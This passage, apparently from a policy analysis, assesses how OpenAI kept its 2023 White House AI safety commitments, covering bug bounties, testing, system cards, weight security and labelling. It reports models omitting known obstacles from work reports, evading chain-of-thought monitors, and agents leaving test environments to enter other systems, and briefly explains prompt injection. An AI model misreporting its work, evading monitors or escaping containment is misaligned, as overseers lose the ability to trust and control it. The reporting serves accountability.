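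According to the study's appendix, OpenAI earned the first point because it had launched a bounty for its systems, and the second because it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". The appendix cites only one source for both, the post in which OpenAI (2023) announced the programme that April. OpenAI offered between $200 and $20,000 for reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. The post doesn't mention an expansion or the behaviour of models.

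The rules of OpenAI's bug bounty programme put problems with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless they also had a verifiable effect on security, TechTarget noted. OpenAI explained in the rules that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs" and so do not fit well within a bounty programme. A researcher could therefore claim a reward for finding a way to read other people's conversations, but not for getting ChatGPT to explain how to make a nerve agent.

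The first point is hard to defend on the study's own criteria, which required a bounty for reports of model vulnerabilities and safety issues and did not count a general company-wide programme. The second is easier to defend, because a company only had to extend an existing programme to its AI systems, and OpenAI's covered the systems its models run on. The scorers were less generous to Salesforce, which had a bounty programme but lost the point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

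If OpenAI loses one point, it has 24 of 30 (80%) and ties with Anthropic. If it loses both, it has 23 (76.7%) and ties with Google, leaving Anthropic alone in first place.

The scoring also counts these two routes as separate tests, although the commitment offered them as alternatives. Adobe took one, adding its image generator to an existing bounty programme, and got half marks for doing everything it had promised. Counting the pledge as a single test that a company could pass by either route would have been more faithful to the text, and would have made 29 tests in total. OpenAI would then have 24 points if its bounty passed, one more than either Anthropic or Google. If its bounty failed, all three would tie on 23, or 79.3%.

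Whether the bounty should pass depends on how literally one reads the pledge, which mentions "unsafe behaviors" only in the option of setting up a new bounty. Stein-Perlman conceded that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment". OpenAI probably met the wording in 2023, but a bounty that paid only for security flaws did little to help outsiders report dangerous behaviour.

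Its later bounties have come closer to that purpose. OpenAI has run private ones on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025. On 25 March 2026, two years and eight months after the pledge, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not qualify as security flaws. It mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For example, it covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a webpage, to trick it into leaking the user's private information. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI will also consider rewarding reports that show plausible and material harm from other actions by its agents.

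This programme would probably earn the first of the study's two points without dispute, but it still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are trivial, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine, and it makes sense not to pay for those. For more serious jailbreaks, researchers must wait for a private campaign and apply to join it, unless OpenAI decides to make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy.

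Researchers need somewhere to report problems as well as a reward for finding them. OpenAI's policy on cataloguing security vulnerabilities also excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour, but OpenAI encourages people to report these through "dedicated channels". AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that elsewhere in the industry there is often no channel, and that most of those that exist impose overly broad confidentiality agreements.

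### Other surveys and grades

In 2024, for the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that the companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws, and public reports. Her survey is less detailed than the scorecard because it drew on the companies' brief replies and comments from outside researchers. Still, OpenAI later got full marks in two of the three areas where she found less evidence of progress, partly because of its Forum membership and a bug bounty that predated the pledge.

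Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained in the same year that the companies had "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. He told Transformer that outsiders did not know exactly what the companies' red-teaming tested for or what it found. This criticism applies less to OpenAI than to some others, at least for o1, because the scorers found external red-teaming results in that model's system card. Amazon described its red-teaming methods but not the results.

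More recent assessments have been less favorable to OpenAI, though they measure different things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and her colleagues based their method, uses 100 indicators to rate how much developers disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and the use of their models. Much of this goes beyond what the companies promised at the White House. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and OpenAI dropped from second in 2023 to sixth in 2025. Publishing less could also lower OpenAI's score if the 2024 scorecard were repeated, even if the company had not changed how it tests or secures its models, because scorers would have less to credit.

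The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI, gave OpenAI a C in its AI Safety Index of July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Unlike the scorers of the White House commitments, the reviewers considered press reports and the companies' answers to a survey, which OpenAI completed. They also judged whether the companies' precautions were adequate, so a company could fully keep a modest promise and still get a poor grade. Wang and her colleagues checked only for public evidence of the precautions.

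OpenAI's C partly reflects the views of the people who awarded it. Several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, and the weakest category across the industry was existential safety, which includes keeping control of highly capable systems. The White House text has no commitment on that subject. But the reviewers also considered promises the companies had made, and concluded that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Those pledges were separate from the 2023 commitments, which never required a pause. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Google DeepMind matched OpenAI's C, so the three companies that led the earlier scorecard also led this one.

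## OpenAI's conduct on testing, reporting, security and labelling

OpenAI's high score for 2024 was based on its own documents, which seldom show how long a test lasted or whether anyone felt able to delay a launch. Journalists, outside testers and former employees have provided some of the missing information, mostly about testing.

### Testing before release

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into a week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the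 three said, "We basically failed at the process."

A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards said, "Let's not do it again." The team had started dry runs a few weeks before the launch and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if a result was alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

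The fallback is the strongest part of this defence because it would have let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But it depended on people recognising a problem quickly, and the team had warned the advisers who review the results that they would have limited time.

The rushed week was also only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on successive versions of the model from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, which may explain some of the later testing.

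Held said the company had tested GPT-4o extensively, both internally and externally, to comply with the White House commitments, so OpenAI evidently accepted that they covered the model. The pledge sets no minimum length for red-teaming and doesn't clearly require it to finish before release. OpenAI therefore kept to the wording, but did less to serve the purpose of finding dangers while the company can still act on them. A team that must finish by a fixed date will find it hard to investigate an unexpected result.

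In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson called such descriptions unfair, said that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous", and pointed to a newly updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told Obsolete that safety work was so divided up inside the company that they "could never really tell what we had promised".

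OpenAI has since acknowledged the faster pace, at least to its staff. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* quotes a 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly" because the company was training models much faster. The memo announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years.

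Shorter cycles do not necessarily make testing worse, because automated tests run quickly and each model may differ less from the last when models arrive more often. But people still need time to interpret the results, and Glaese reports to the executive who is also responsible for research progress.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra, a flagship product, counts in its favour. In August 2026 the company postponed the release over concerns that hackers could use the model to overwhelm defenders, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and it did not release the model until 3 September. The company was facing criticism of its practices after security incidents, so public pressure may have contributed to the delay.

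The second concerns GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October, 22 days before its public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions, including one without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. An early version without those filters rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the flaw was in a backup safeguard.

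SecureBio also received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later, four days before release. For this model at least, outside experts tested something close to the final product, and their findings changed it. Ee and O'Brien could not tell from the 2023 commitments whether either would happen.

Government testers have also had access to OpenAI's models, under an August 2024 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renegotiated the agreement in 2026, and an executive order that June set up a voluntary framework for federal review of models. OpenAI has gone beyond the wording of the 2023 pledge here, since the pledge required independent experts but not government access. The arrangement remains voluntary, so the company still decides whether to release a model.

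### Public reports

OpenAI usually publishes a system card with a flagship model, but it has been less consistent with other releases.

| Release | System card |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | August 2024 |
| Deep research, 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | Not covered by the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Same day |
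| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November 2026 | Same day |

Deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, ran on a version of o3. That model was more capable than any OpenAI had released at the time, so the pledge almost certainly covered it. The first subscribers used the tool for about three weeks before OpenAI published its system card, and GPT-4o users waited nearly three months for theirs. Neither delay violated the pledge's wording, because the companies had set no deadline. But the reports they pledged to publish were supposed to help users understand a system's limitations, and the earliest users of both products had to start without one.

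GPT-4.1 is a more serious case. OpenAI promoted it as a significant improvement on GPT-4o in areas such as coding, but told TechCrunch that the model would get no separate system card because it was "not a frontier model". Heidecke said in May 2025 that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. That month OpenAI included GPT-4.1 on a new public page of safety test results.

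This reasoning is a sensible way to set priorities, since a model weaker than one already on sale is less likely to create a new danger. But it fits the pledge only if the threshold in the scope clause rises as the industry releases stronger models. The better reading is that the threshold is fixed, which put GPT-4.1 in scope because it was more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI could still have argued that the release was not "significant", but that would have been hard to reconcile with its marketing. OpenAI probably broke the pledge as worded, and the page of test results was only a partial substitute for the promised report.

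OpenAI could not have given the same excuse for GPT-5.4 Pro, which it offered as a stronger version of GPT-5.4. It could instead have said that Pro was a variant of a model it had already reported on. That defence is reasonable if the two models behave alike, but users need test results to know whether they do.

More recently, OpenAI has covered smaller releases by extending existing system cards. In September 2026 it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card. In October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations, mental health and users under 18. A similar addendum for GPT-4.1 would have avoided most of the dispute over that release.

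#### What the newest card covers

Under the pledge, each report should cover safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers safety evaluations, with separate sections on the three categories that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Self-replication, one of the five areas that the 2023 pledge singled out for red-teaming, is not a tracked category.

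The card also includes unflattering results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists several from the card's opening summary. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. The card also reports misaligned behaviour found by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, credited OpenAI for reporting plainly but doubted that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

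Readers can learn a good deal from this about the model's limitations and how it performed under attack. Fairness and bias are less prominent. The pledge names both, but neither appears in the opening summary of this card or of the GPT-6 Astra card. The pledge requires only a discussion of them, so a short passage later in the card would satisfy it.

OpenAI also publishes corrections to its system cards. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised some health scores because it had misconfigured the tests. It also expanded its account of the alignment tests' limitations, noting that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI made both changes after people had begun using the model.

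#### The resignation of the reports' lead author

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he wanted the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants. In an NPR interview a week later, he repeated that the culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

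Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable.

OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It made a fuller case that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes several layers of protection: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards after release. A company with working safeguards at each stage can tolerate some failures at any one of them. Robinson objects that some failures are becoming too large to learn from safely.

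In these press accounts, Robinson does not allege that the reports were false or that OpenAI suppressed them, so his resignation is not evidence that OpenAI broke its reporting pledge. It is a reason not to treat the reports as proof that OpenAI was cautious, because a system card can describe a model's dangers accurately even if the company had too little time to reduce them.

### Security of model weights

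OpenAI has disclosed some of its controls on access to weights. In a June 2024 post on research security, it said that more than one person had to approve access to the storage holding research weights, and that it restricted which internet addresses its research systems could reach. According to its GPT-6 Astra card, the company also encrypts checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and has tightened access to them. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new rules until the work complied. These measures match the pledge's duties on access and secure storage, though outsiders have only OpenAI's description of them.

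OpenAI has revealed much less about insider threats. Bot Mutiny noted a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. That suggests someone at the company investigates leaks, but it is weak evidence of the "robust" detection programme OpenAI promised. Such a programme can also discourage employees from raising concerns outside the company. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to free their workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about risks.

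OpenAI's best-known security breach happened in early 2023, before it made the commitments. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems and taken details from a forum where employees discussed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

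Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident before he joined.

The intrusion did not break the pledge, because OpenAI had not yet made it, and the hacker did not get the model weights. But the 2023 text does not require OpenAI to disclose a breach, so the public might not learn of it if someone did steal the weights. In 2026 OpenAI's agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, which was a failure to contain models rather than a theft of their weights.

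OpenAI has not visibly broken the wording of this commitment, but an auditor would need access to the company to determine whether OpenAI has kept it.

### Labelling images, video and sound

In February 2024 OpenAI began attaching provenance data to images from DALL-E 3, its image generator at the time. It used the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee it joined that May. The data is a signed record, stored in the image file, that identifies the tool that made the image. DALL-E 3 had come out in the autumn of 2023, so its first images had no such record. This did not break the pledge, which covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its labelling method.

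OpenAI later applied the same standard to its video generator, Sora, and added a visible watermark to most videos. It warns on its help pages that most social media sites strip the standard's hidden metadata from uploaded images and that screenshots remove it too. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 by uploading a Sora video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a notice in the description. Visible watermarks survive copying better, but tools for erasing Sora's appeared within days of Sora 2's launch.

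According to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies promised "robust" mechanisms, but they did not define the word. A signed record is robust against forgery, since a stranger can't easily fake OpenAI's signature, but it is easy to remove, which matters more to someone who sees a fake image on social media. The platforms share the blame, because they could preserve and display the record.

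A detection tool can help when the record is missing. In May 2024 OpenAI opened one for DALL-E 3 images to selected researchers and journalism organisations. In the company's own tests, it recognised about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. If a newsroom checked 10,000 pictures, 100 of them from DALL-E 3 and the rest from cameras, the tool would find about 98 of the 100 and could wrongly flag nearly 50 of the others, so up to about a third of its alarms would be false. It was also less reliable at distinguishing DALL-E 3 images from those made by other companies' generators.

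The pledge required companies to develop such tools but not to make them available to everyone, so OpenAI's restricted release met the wording, and Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point. But the stated aim was to "enable users to understand" whether content is AI-generated, and ordinary users could not run the tool.

Audio labelling is the least settled part. The pledge covers audio but exempts the default voices of AI assistants, which include ChatGPT's standard voices. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built a watermark into Voice Engine, a system that imitates a person's voice from a short sample, but only a small group of partners could use the system then. For its public text-to-speech service, OpenAI requires developers to tell listeners that the voice is artificial, but this does little to stop a developer who wants to deceive them. It is also unclear which audio generators the pledge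 covers, because the scope clause names no audio model that later ones must surpass to be covered.
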